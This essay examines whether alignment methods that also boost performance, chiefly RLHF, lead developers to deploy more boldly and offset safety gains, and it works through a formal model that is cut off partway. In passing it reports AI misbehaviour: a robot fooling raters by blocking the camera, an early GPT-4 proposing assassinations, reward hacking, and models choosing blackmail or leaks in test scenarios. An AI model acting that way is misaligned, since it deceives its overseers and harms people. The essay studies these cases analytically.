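# Risk compensation and AI alignment methods that also raise performance

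## What risk compensation is and how it could apply to AI alignment

Risk compensation is taking more risk because something has become safer. Better brakes let a car stop in a shorter distance, for example, but many drivers respond by changing how they drive. They may go faster or follow the car in front more closely, which offsets some of the safety gained from the brakes. Researchers have studied risk compensation mostly on roads, and less in workplaces and sport. Since about 2022, a small group of writers has asked whether it could also happen in artificial intelligence, where some of the methods that make AI models better behaved also make them more useful. Developers might treat the better behaviour as a reason to release more powerful systems more widely, and so lose part or all of the safety gain.

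### From brakes to a measure of lost safety

The brakes example comes from Gibson and Crooks (1938). *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving* described drivers as continually comparing the clear path ahead of the car, called the field, with the shortest distance in which the car could stop, called the stopping zone. A driver can speed up until the zone nearly fills the field, at which point, Gibson and Crooks wrote, driving begins to feel dangerous. Better brakes shrink the zone, but the driver soon learns this and keeps the old ratio between zone and field, so better brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer". If we ignore reaction time, brakes that are 20% stronger let a driver go about 10% faster and still stop in the same distance, but a crash at the new speed would carry about 20% more energy.

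Whether drivers really keep the ratio constant is another matter. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, quotes an early doubter, the British statistician R. J. Smeed. Smeed granted in 1949 that drivers would nearly always respond to better roads by going somewhat faster. He saw no reason why this should always produce exactly as many accidents as before, and advised choosing the measures that ended in fewer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman took the question to national crash figures in a study of American car safety rules, and many economists have since called risk compensation the Peltzman effect. (Risk homeostasis is a stronger theory, in which people adjust until risk returns to a level they have chosen.)

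Smeed's objection makes the argument one about size. The measure of size is the offset, the share of a safety gain lost to changed behaviour:

offset = 1 − (actual fall in risk ÷ fall expected had behaviour stayed the same)

If a new rule is expected to cut deaths by 20% and they fall by only 5%, the offset is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. An offset between zero and 100% is partial. At 100% it is full, meaning the measure achieved nothing, and above 100% the measure made things worse. The offset can also be negative, if people respond to the measure by taking extra care. Evans writes the same relation as actual change = (1 + f) × expected change, where f is the users' reaction, so the offset is −f.

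Road research has found cases across most of that range. In a 1976 experiment on closed roads, Evans and a colleague had drivers in a stationary car judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one. Full acceleration gave the drivers half a second more margin than restricted acceleration, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the added margin. Evans also reports a worse result from a study of painted pedestrian crossings, where over five years drivers hit 177 people in 400 marked crossings and 31 in 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but even allowing for that, about twice as many were hit there.

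Observing an offset does not show what caused it, though. Evans avoided the term "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation into the name of the observation. The pedestrians may have knowingly traded some safety for convenience, or they may have overestimated how much the paint protected them. The same ambiguity applies to AI.

### The hypothesis in four links

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. At that stage it can continue a passage plausibly, but this is different from answering a question well or refusing to help with a crime. An alignment method is a technique meant to make the model act as its developer intends. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that this intention usually has two parts. For example, a company wants its chatbot to help customers and also to refuse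 requests for help with a bioweapon.

Capability is what a model can do. Guest and colleagues count a system as more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average across a wider set. In formal models of risk compensation, "capability" often also means how widely a developer deploys a system. The alignment tax is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a model safer. If the safer version also performs better, the tax is negative.

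Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known candidate for a negative tax. People compare a model's answers and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second model that scores answers roughly as the raters would, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. What the first model learns depends on which answers the raters prefer. Guest and colleagues note that developers have used RLHF both to improve summaries and to train models to decline harmful requests.

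The hypothesis under examination runs as follows:

1. An alignment method makes a model both safer and better at its work.
2. Developers adopt the method for the sake of the performance.
3. Because the model seems safer, they deploy more boldly: a more powerful model, sooner, to more people or with more freedom to act.
4. Total risk falls by less than it would have done with deployment unchanged, or it rises.

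Suppose a method halves the chance of harm each time someone uses a model. If the developer responds by doubling the model's use, total harm is unchanged and the offset is 100%. If use triples, total harm is 50% higher than at the start and the offset is 200%, even though each use is safer than before. A full offset can still be acceptable, since society gets twice the useful work for the same harm. It looks worse if the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision.

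### Three effects that are easy to mistake for it

The arithmetic above assumes that use grew *because* the model became safer. With a method like RLHF, use might grow for other reasons, and a safety gain could be lost in other ways.

The most awkward case is the capability externality, a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of truthfulness. Some people treat it as a safety goal, but making a model more truthful predictably makes it more capable too. Such a gain can also lead to further gains. Guest and colleagues suggest that because RLHF made OpenAI's GPT-4 more useful, customers may have been readier to pay for it, which would have given OpenAI more money to train its successors. None of this requires anyone to feel safer. A jump in deployment after a developer adopts RLHF is therefore weak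 evidence of risk compensation, because better performance alone would produce one.

Crowding out concerns the amount of safety work. If a university group publishes an improvement to RLHF and a company then cancels its own project on the same problem, total safety work grows by less than the group hoped. The company spends less on safety, but its deployment need not be any bolder, since it could release the same model on the same day. Guest and colleagues raise the possibility of crowding out for publicly funded alignment research, which may replace work that companies would have done anyway.

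People can also simply misjudge the risk. RLHF rewards what looks good to raters, who make mistakes. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A developer misled in the same way might release a model it would otherwise have held back. A whole society can make the same error. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, misbehaved in public in 2023, and RLHF could probably have hidden the worst of it. Guest and colleagues think it may have been lucky that Microsoft had not done this, because the episode alerted people to the problem without causing much harm, and the fix might not have worked on stronger models.

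Risk compensation can occur even when a developer knows exactly how much risk remains, because it may decide that the product is now worth that risk. Correcting mistaken beliefs would not change such a decision. In practice, risk compensation and overconfidence in a method will often occur together, as they may have at the painted crossings, and a developer that overrates a method will probably compensate too much.

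GPT-4 shows how hard it is to identify risk compensation even in a well-documented case, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the safety training. OpenAI first used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible, then trained it further to be more harmless. A tester who tried the version in between found that it did its best to fulfil any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it proposed assassinating leaders in the field and named them. According to Guest and colleagues, nobody suggests that OpenAI ever meant to release that version. If OpenAI would otherwise not have released GPT-4 at all, then the second round of training added whatever harm the released model caused. If OpenAI would otherwise have released it slightly later with some other safeguard, the second round probably reduced harm.

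### How the argument reached AI

People who study races between rivals were the first to apply risk compensation to AI. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states competing to deploy a risky technology. They separated the direct effect of making a given version safer from the risk compensation effect, in which the improvement leads states to deploy more dangerous versions. They also distinguished risk compensation from moral hazard, where a decision-maker takes more risk because someone else will bear the harm. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model, expects risk compensation to reduce most safety gains without eliminating them, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets, but thinks competition could make AI different.

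A single developer could produce the effect even without a rival. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" of middling safety, where a system is safe enough to be worth releasing for the developer but still too risky for everyone else. A developer would not release a very unsafe system because doing so would hurt the developer too, and a very safe system does little harm when released. Some alignment researchers have conceded a version of this point about their own work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a way of reading and steering a model's internal states, lists as a possible harm that people may worry less about models that only pretend to be aligned, and that developers or countries may then race harder.

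*AI Safety* (2024) goes further, comparing safety measures to the chalk on a climber's hands, which lets the climber get higher before falling. It argues that if an AI system keeps growing more powerful and a safety measure merely postpones the first failure, the failure will be worse when it comes. This follows only if the measure is certain to postpone failure to a more dangerous point, so the argument does not apply to a measure with a good chance of preventing the failure altogether.

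Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, argues that company leaders and governments will probably refuse to deploy a system while a problem they understand remains open. Solving that problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems they do not understand. One commenter distrusted arguments that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the usual case against capabilities research relies on much the same reasoning. He also acknowledged a more specific objection, that work on the first kind of problem may build the knowledge needed to solve the second.

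All of these are arguments about what developers would do under certain assumptions. None of them measures an offset.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a method improves both safety and performance, researchers would want to test the same model before and after applying it, and find fewer harmful failures and higher scores on ordinary tasks. *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes roughly this comparison when it observes that GPT-4 is more useful and more aligned than its base model, but that difference reflects everything OpenAI did to the base model and can't be attributed to any particular method. The safety and performance scores may also count the same improvement twice. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that if scores on a safety test closely follow general capability, they will tend to rise as models get more capable, even though overall risk may not fall. The hypothesis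 does not cover methods that make models safer only by clearly reducing their performance.

Developers' motives for adopting a method are harder to observe. If they are quicker to adopt methods that improve their products than equally protective methods that do not, that would suggest a commercial motive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests this pattern is likely, arguing that safety techniques are more likely to be used when they are simple to add and reduce capability only slightly, but it does not count actual adoptions. If developers were also quick to spend money on safeguards with no commercial return, that would be evidence against a commercial motive. Motives matter less to the argument than its other steps, because a developer that adopted RLHF purely out of concern for safety could still respond to the result by deploying more boldly.

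The strongest evidence that the new method led to bolder deployment would be a developer citing it when releasing a model or feature previously held back on safety grounds. Evidence that the developer would have released the same thing on the same date anyway would count heavily against this explanation. We should expect the same release with or without the method from a company already at its performance limit, meaning the most capability it would or could deploy if safety were no concern. Such a company is not holding back for safety, so bolder deployment would not offset any safety gain from the method.

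Total risk is the hardest to measure. Calculating an offset requires the actual change in harm and the change that would have occurred had deployment stayed fixed, and the second can only be estimated. Researchers could in principle count common harms, such as bad advice or successful fraud, and compare the counts with the growth in use, but they can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. Even for road safety, which has long crash records, Evans judged the uncertainty generally too great to give f a specific value, and instead sorted most safety measures into broad bands.

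## Which alignment methods raise performance, and why developers adopt them

Researchers have measured how particular alignment methods affect models, though total risk may be hard to measure. Developers have also said a fair amount about why they use these methods. RLHF is the best documented of them. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed comparisons of models with and without it. Their results show that RLHF can improve behaviour and performance together, but only for some kinds of behaviour.

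### How human feedback improves a model

OpenAI's GPT-3 had only learned to continue text. When someone asked it for a short story in French about a frog travelling back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story prompts about other characters instead of a story, which is a plausible way to continue a page of writing prompts.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which did write the story. The company hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

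1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, many of them taken from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. This step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the scoring model, known as the reward model.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the tuned model to score well with the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts.

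The contractors' rankings combine several judgements. An answer with an invented fact is both less honest and less useful, so a contractor has two reasons to rank it lower, and training against such answers makes the model more honest and more useful. But if the user asks for something harmful, the most helpful answer differs from the safest one, and the result depends on which the developer told the contractors to prefer.

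Tuning made GPT-3 much more useful. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Tuning also improved some behaviour. On tasks where the answer should have relied only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

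The results on toxicity and bias were less encouraging. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. It was also no less biased. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm. Much of the improvement was that the model followed instructions better, which makes it safer with a well-meaning user but more dangerous with a hostile one.

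After the third step, the model also did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in.

### When the tax becomes a bonus

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that whether RLHF lowered a model's performance depended on the model's size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they applied RLHF to models of various sizes and averaged each model's accuracy on seven language tests. Small models got substantially worse. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better when they had to answer without examples, and did about as well as before when the prompt included a few. RLHF also improved the programming of models that Anthropic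 had already trained on code. Bai and colleagues warned that anyone who studied only small models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how alignment affects performance.

They also collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness, both of which developers want. In one set of conversations, contractors picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and picked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, because an answer can be both helpful and harmful, such as one that helps with a bank robbery. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Training on both sets produced assistants that were very helpful and much less harmful, and larger reward models handled the mixture better.

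So the performance gain is a result of the training as a whole. Nothing in these results suggests that learning to refuse would by itself have raised performance, and too much of it produced evasive, useless answers. A developer interested only in performance would have had good reason to collect the first set of conversations but little reason to collect the second.

### How much of safety overlaps with capability

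In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed that researchers track capability externalities by reporting what a method does to general ability as well as to safety, and that they aim for a better ratio of safety to capabilities. They gave no formula for the ratio, so the proposal is more a reporting practice than a metric. They had reservations about RLHF because users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences about everyday tasks can amount to making it smarter.

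Two years later, *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with a larger group, measured the overlap. The group collected several dozen models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the models differed most, which accounted for 71% of the variation in scores among chat models. A model's capabilities score was its position along that direction. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the scores on each safety test, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both and −1 means the order is reversed. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model.

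| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that judges prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers that users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Matching stated confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
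| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, a test of what judges prefer measures capability about as well as an ordinary capability test. *Safetywashing* concluded that around half of the safety tests it examined were closely tied to capability. The tests at the bottom of the table matter just as much for the hypothesis, because on those tests the more capable models were less safe.

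These comparisons are between different models, but the hypothesis is about what a method does to one model. A method could improve both scores even if the two were unrelated across the industry. *Safetywashing* also makes a more relevant comparison, between base models and chat models, which developers have tuned to act as assistants. The chat models' calibration error was 11.5% higher on average. Tuning seems to have made them more useful but less trustworthy in this respect.

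Later work has mostly found less overlap between capability and safety where the stakes are higher. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its user rating on Chatbot Arena. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured general knowledge in models released in 2024 and 2025. More knowledgeable models did better at multi-step retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved somewhat worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44 across 21 models). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to 40 models. Neither negative correlation is evidence that greater capability brings this kind of safety.

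In the same data, models from different developers with similar knowledge scores differed a good deal in safety. Among models from the same developer, the relationship between knowledge scores and safety averaged close to zero. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Wang and colleagues caution that they can't say what caused the differences, and the data include only a few models from each developer. Still, this sort of safety seems to depend on what a developer chooses to do.

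The safety tests themselves are also open to doubt. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests supposedly measuring the same thing often agreed only weakly. BBQ-accuracy, a common bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. It is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. Even the tests that *Safetywashing* had cleared do not measure a single quality called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared them using *Safetywashing*'s data and found that many had very little correlation with each other, apart from three tests of resistance to attack.

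The first link therefore holds for part of what people mean by safety. Methods that make answers more accurate and closer to what users asked for improve both safety and performance. The evidence is poor that making models resist misuse, or hold back when they have the chance to do harm, also raises performance. A developer that treated better answers as evidence of progress on misuse or restraint would be taking on extra risk in response to a safety improvement it hadn't made.

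### A test case: rewarding each step of reasoning

If developers adopt alignment methods for their performance, they can also be expected to drop them when something else performs better. Process supervision is one case where this can be checked. Models learning mathematics are usually trained with outcome supervision, which rewards a correct final answer. A model can then learn to reach correct answers through bad reasoning, because nobody checks the steps. Process supervision gives feedback on every step.

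OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared a reward model trained on final answers with one trained on individual steps. For each problem in a standard set, the researchers generated many solutions, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. They then counted how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. The step-trained model did better throughout, and its lead grew as the number of solutions per problem increased.

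OpenAI argued that process supervision was also the safer method, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved and can follow. It therefore said the method had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", and suggested that this could increase adoption. Data supported only the claim about performance, though. A reader of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected on the forum LessWrong that the experiments were about capability and that the case for safety relied on analogy.

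The expected adoption did not follow. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made rapid progress in 2024 and 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of how it trained one. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, only for correct answers and the right format, both of which simple rules could check. DeepSeek used no trained reward model for reasoning tasks, whether for steps or for outcomes, because it had found that in large-scale training the model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power.

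DeepSeek had tried process supervision first. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the company's report, lists DeepSeek's reasons for giving it up. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct before seeing where it leads, and using a model as the judge brought back reward hacking.

OpenAI's and DeepSeek's findings are compatible. In 2023, OpenAI compared two trained reward models, and the one trained to judge individual steps did better. By 2025 there was a third option, checking answers by rule, which avoids using a trained reward model that the language model could learn to exploit. A method's alignment tax is measured against the best alternative, so it can go from negative to positive when a better alternative appears, even if the method itself hasn't changed.

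Other developers seem to have made the same choice. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, attributes much of the progress in reasoning to rewards for checkable answers, and describes early efforts to combine them with rewards for steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, report that most reinforcement learning methods for reasoning still reward only the outcome. They propose a new way to use feedback on steps, on the grounds that it would make models reason better.

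DeepSeek did keep human feedback. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the finished R1 went through another round of reinforcement learning to match human preferences. We would expect this pattern if developers keep the methods that raise performance. But this is only one company's record, and DeepSeek's complaint about reward hacking was partly about reliability, which also matters for safety.

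### What developers say about their motives

The researchers who developed these methods expected performance to affect adoption, and they gave reasons for using the methods that even a company with no interest in safety could accept. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," Ouyang and colleagues wrote, and they worried that a loss of performance would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models. They also reported that tuning the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, yet did more for customers than making the model a hundred times larger. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without such training.

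*What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, gives some idea of how people inside the companies saw these decisions. DeepMind presented Sparrow, its first chatbot trained with RLHF, as alignment work, which later contributed to its commercial model Gemini. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, later said that the raw models had not been compelling to talk to: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." At OpenAI, some researchers regarded WebGPT, a model that could search the web, as an alignment project because they expected a model that looks things up to be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

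The history goes further and argues that many of the safety justifications were rationalisations, since the work was so close to what someone trying to maximise capability would have done. This inference is weaker than the historical evidence behind it. If a method improves both safety and capability, a sincere safety researcher and an ambitious product manager will choose the same project, so we can't infer their motives from that choice.

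Developers also adopt safeguards that make a product worse for some of its users, which is a better test of their motives. Anthropic collected its second set of conversations although a purely helpful assistant would have done more of what people asked. OpenAI worked to stop early users from generating pornography with its models, and later built guardrails and monitoring for its products. *What just happened?* suggests calling this "product safety" or, less charitably, "brand safety". Such measures may still be profitable, because a company can lose more from a scandal than it gains by answering a few more requests. But they show that the second link is too narrow if it means that developers care only about performance. The large differences that Wang and colleagues found between developers also suggest that other motives matter, because all developers face pressure to perform.

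### Would it have happened anyway?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that companies use advances in alignment almost instantly. Getting a model to do what people want helps a company ship products sooner and gives its engineers better tools for building the next model. On this view, no technical safety work is sure to benefit humanity regardless of how companies use it. RLHF fits the claim well, but process supervision fits it badly. A company announced process supervision as an advance in both alignment and performance, yet according to the leading open account of a reasoning model, that model's developers abandoned the method. Critch's claim seems to hold only when the advance is still the best way to get a better product.

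The main reply is that companies would have found such methods without help from people worried about safety. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF for language models at OpenAI, argued this in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought that someone would inevitably have developed RLHF, and that its commercial importance was still modest because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, working on it early let researchers fix simple problems before hard ones and study how the method fails. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. He doubted that withholding RLHF to avoid a false sense of security would push anyone towards deeper solutions, because people would find another superficial fix or adopt RLHF later.

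Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He believed RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal, and that ChatGPT was easy to use and surprised people who had not been following progress. Their numerical estimates were closer than their arguments had suggested. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates are for the whole release, so the share due to RLHF would be smaller.

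Much of their disagreement is about whether imitation alone would have been good enough. *What just happened?* cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano, stating that the 1.3-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter model trained by imitation. This is a misreading. The larger model it beat was the untuned GPT-3, and the imitation-trained model was only the baseline for scoring the others. In a more relevant comparison from the InstructGPT paper, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to the imitation-trained baseline about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but it doesn't measure how many customers would have stayed away without it.

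Habryka later offered Microsoft's Sydney as a natural experiment. One outside commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation without RLHF, and Habryka said it behaved badly enough to be economically unviable. But the experiment is not clean, because Sydney could search the web and users planted pages for it to find, which they could not do with ChatGPT.

*What just happened?* has a stronger reply to Christiano's point about abrupt progress later. Progress in AI builds on itself, so early work usually makes more later work possible. People who speed up one input, such as algorithms or investment, tend to assume that another will remain scarce and slow overall progress. If enough of them assume this about different inputs, none will remain scarce enough to slow it. Christiano conceded that the best argument for harm was about safety-minded people helping to train large language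 models in the first place, more than about RLHF.

The hypothesis depends more on why companies wanted RLHF than on who would have invented it. If several companies would have adopted it within a few years anyway, the most likely reason is that it made products people would use. The argument that alignment researchers are not to blame for speeding up AI therefore also supports the claim that developers had a commercial motive, which the second link requires.

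## How one developer trades a safety gain for more capability

When a method adopted for its performance also makes a model safer, the developer can keep offering the same model to the same customers at lower risk, or it can use the safety gain to pursue more capability. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) modelled this choice for a developer with no rivals. He found that even a developer that knows the risks exactly may add so much capability in response to a safety gain that catastrophe becomes more likely.

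### The developer's choice

In the model, a deployed system either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The chance that it is safe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, depends on two quantities. S is the amount of safety work behind the system. C is its capability, including how widely the developer deploys it. Survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp is the exponential function. When C is zero, survival is certain. It falls as C rises, but more slowly if S is large, so a developer with twice the safety work can deploy twice the capability at the same risk.

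Risk analysts call the ratio C/S a cumulative hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same exponential form for the loss of human control over AI. In its example, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. The paper also points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so the numbers below illustrate the argument and are not estimates for any real system.

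The developer's payoff is zero if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't. C is the AI's capability, measured in units of value to the developer, and k is how much better the developer thinks life without AI is than the catastrophe. The developer chooses C to maximise its expected payoff, P(C + k), where P is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe.

A little more capability raises the payoff but lowers the chance of receiving it. To find the point where the two effects balance, we differentiate the expected payoff with respect to C and set the result to zero:

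exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be. That gives C + k = S, or

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, this would be negative, so the developer chooses C = 0 instead. C = 0 stands for the most capability that carries no risk of catastrophe, so the developer may still have AI.

### Three cases

Substituting the developer's choice into the survival formula gives P = exp(−1 + k/S), so the effect of safety work on survival depends on k. The table shows what happens when S doubles from 2 to 4.

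| k | Capability chosen | Survival | Survival had C stayed the same | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3, then 5 | 0.22, then 0.29 | 0.47 | 75% |
| 0 | 2, then 4 | 0.37, then 0.37 | 0.61 | 100% |
| 1 | 1, then 3 | 0.61, then 0.47 | 0.78 | 178% |

If k is zero, the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe. It doubles its capability when safety doubles, so the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, the developer thinks life without AI is even worse than the catastrophe. It takes enormous risks to begin with, and safety work raises the chance of survival somewhat.

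Trammell considers a positive k the most plausible case, and in that case more safety work raises the risk of catastrophe. With k = 1, the risk starts at 39%. Doubling the safety work would have cut it by 17.2 percentage points if the developer had left capability alone. Instead, the developer adds capability, and the risk rises by 13.4 points, to 53%. The added capability therefore offsets about 178% of the safety gain (1 + 13.4/17.2).

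A developer who values life without AI responds strongly to a safety gain because it was cautious at first. It had a lot to lose compared with what AI offered, so it chose a low C and has a lot of room to raise it once AI becomes safer. At the developer's preferred C, one more unit of capability raises the payoff by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers survival by an equal proportion, 1/S. When S doubles, the second proportion halves, so the developer adds capability until the first has halved too, which happens when C + k doubles. With k = 1, C + k goes from 2 to 4, so C triples. Because capability has grown more than safety, the hazard C/S is higher than before.

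### Why safety work acts like a price cut

Trammell compares the developer to a shopper choosing between carrots and potatoes. If the government pays for better carrot farming, carrots get cheaper and the shopper will probably buy more of them. She might spend some of the savings on potatoes, or she might replace some potatoes with carrots, so a government that wanted people to eat more potatoes wouldn't normally subsidise carrots. In this analogy, carrots are capability and potatoes are survival. Safety work is like the carrot subsidy because it lets the developer gain more capability for each bit of survival it gives up.

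In *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* (Econlib, 2023), David Henderson also describes risk compensation as an application of the law of demand. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but they spend more on it in total only if demand is elastic, meaning that the quantity they buy grows by a larger proportion than the price falls. In Trammell's model, each unit of capability adds 1/S to the hazard, so 1/S corresponds to the price and the total hazard, C/S, corresponds to total spending. Safety work therefore raises the hazard only if the developer's demand for capability is elastic. This makes some offset a much safer prediction than an offset above 100%.

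The answer also depends on how survival falls as capability grows. One commenter on the post objected that some useful applications of AI plainly pose no threat of catastrophe, whereas in the formula even a small increase in C above zero is dangerous. Trammell replied that C = 0 already allows for harmless applications, and that a curve on which risk starts very gently gives much the same result. His example was P = 1 − C²/S, where survival at k = 0 is always two thirds. Safety gains can still backfire on this curve at k = 1, where raising S from 5 to 16 moves C from 1 to 2 and lowers survival from 0.80 to 0.75.

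He overstates his results by claiming that they all hold for another curve, P = S/(C + S). On that curve, the chance of survival falls so slowly as capability rises that, once S exceeds k, more capability always raises the expected payoff. The developer then has no best finite choice and would add as much capability as it could.

### What a performance limit changes

In the model so far, C can grow forever, and each unit is worth as much as the last. Real developers eventually reach a performance limit because they run out of customers, computing power or things worth building. Suppose the limit is 3 and k is still 1. The developer follows the rule C = S − 1 until C reaches 3, and C stays at 3 after that.

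| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, C | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 |

Survival is U-shaped. It falls while the developer is expanding, is lowest when the developer hits the limit, and then rises because further safety work can no longer trigger more expansion. The bottom of the U is the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues described.

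The size of an improvement therefore matters. Raising S from 2 to 4 has an offset of 178%, but raising it from 2 to 10 in one step has an offset of about 55%, because the developer reaches its limit partway. A series of modest improvements could look harmful for some time before it started to help.

Aircraft seem to have been through both halves of the U. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, Trammell argues, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements made flying safe enough to be worth doing, and so made crashes possible on a large scale. Once planes were in wide use, further safety work greatly lowered the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines had little reason to respond by flying recklessly, which would have offered passengers a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved on the safety video. (Motor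 racing is closer to the other half, because a little more speed can win a race.)

Heroin is his example of something still far from its limit. It now causes fewer deaths than alcohol, largely because its dangers deter people from using it. He thinks that if someone made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually use it than now drink, and it might then kill more people than alcohol does. This is a guess about a drug nobody has made, but it shows why current deaths are a poor guide to the effect of making something safer.

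The sharp corner at the limit is artificial. Trammell notes that safety concerns probably always limit a developer a little, so a small offset would remain even on the rising side. If planes became 1% safer, people wouldn't fly 1% more miles, but they might fly slightly more.

### A method that raises the limit as well

In Trammell's model, safety work only makes a system safer. RLHF also made AI systems more useful, which we can represent by letting the method raise the performance limit along with S.

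Suppose again that k = 1, and that a developer starts with S = 4 and a limit of 3. It deploys 3 units of capability, and survival is 0.47. A method that only raised S to 10 would leave capability at 3 and raise survival to 0.74. But suppose the method also raises the limit to 6, because the better product is worth offering to more people and for more purposes. With S = 10, the developer would like to deploy 9 units, but the limit restricts it to 6. Survival is then exp(−0.6), or 0.55. The method still makes catastrophe less likely, but the added capability cancels about 72% of the safety gain.

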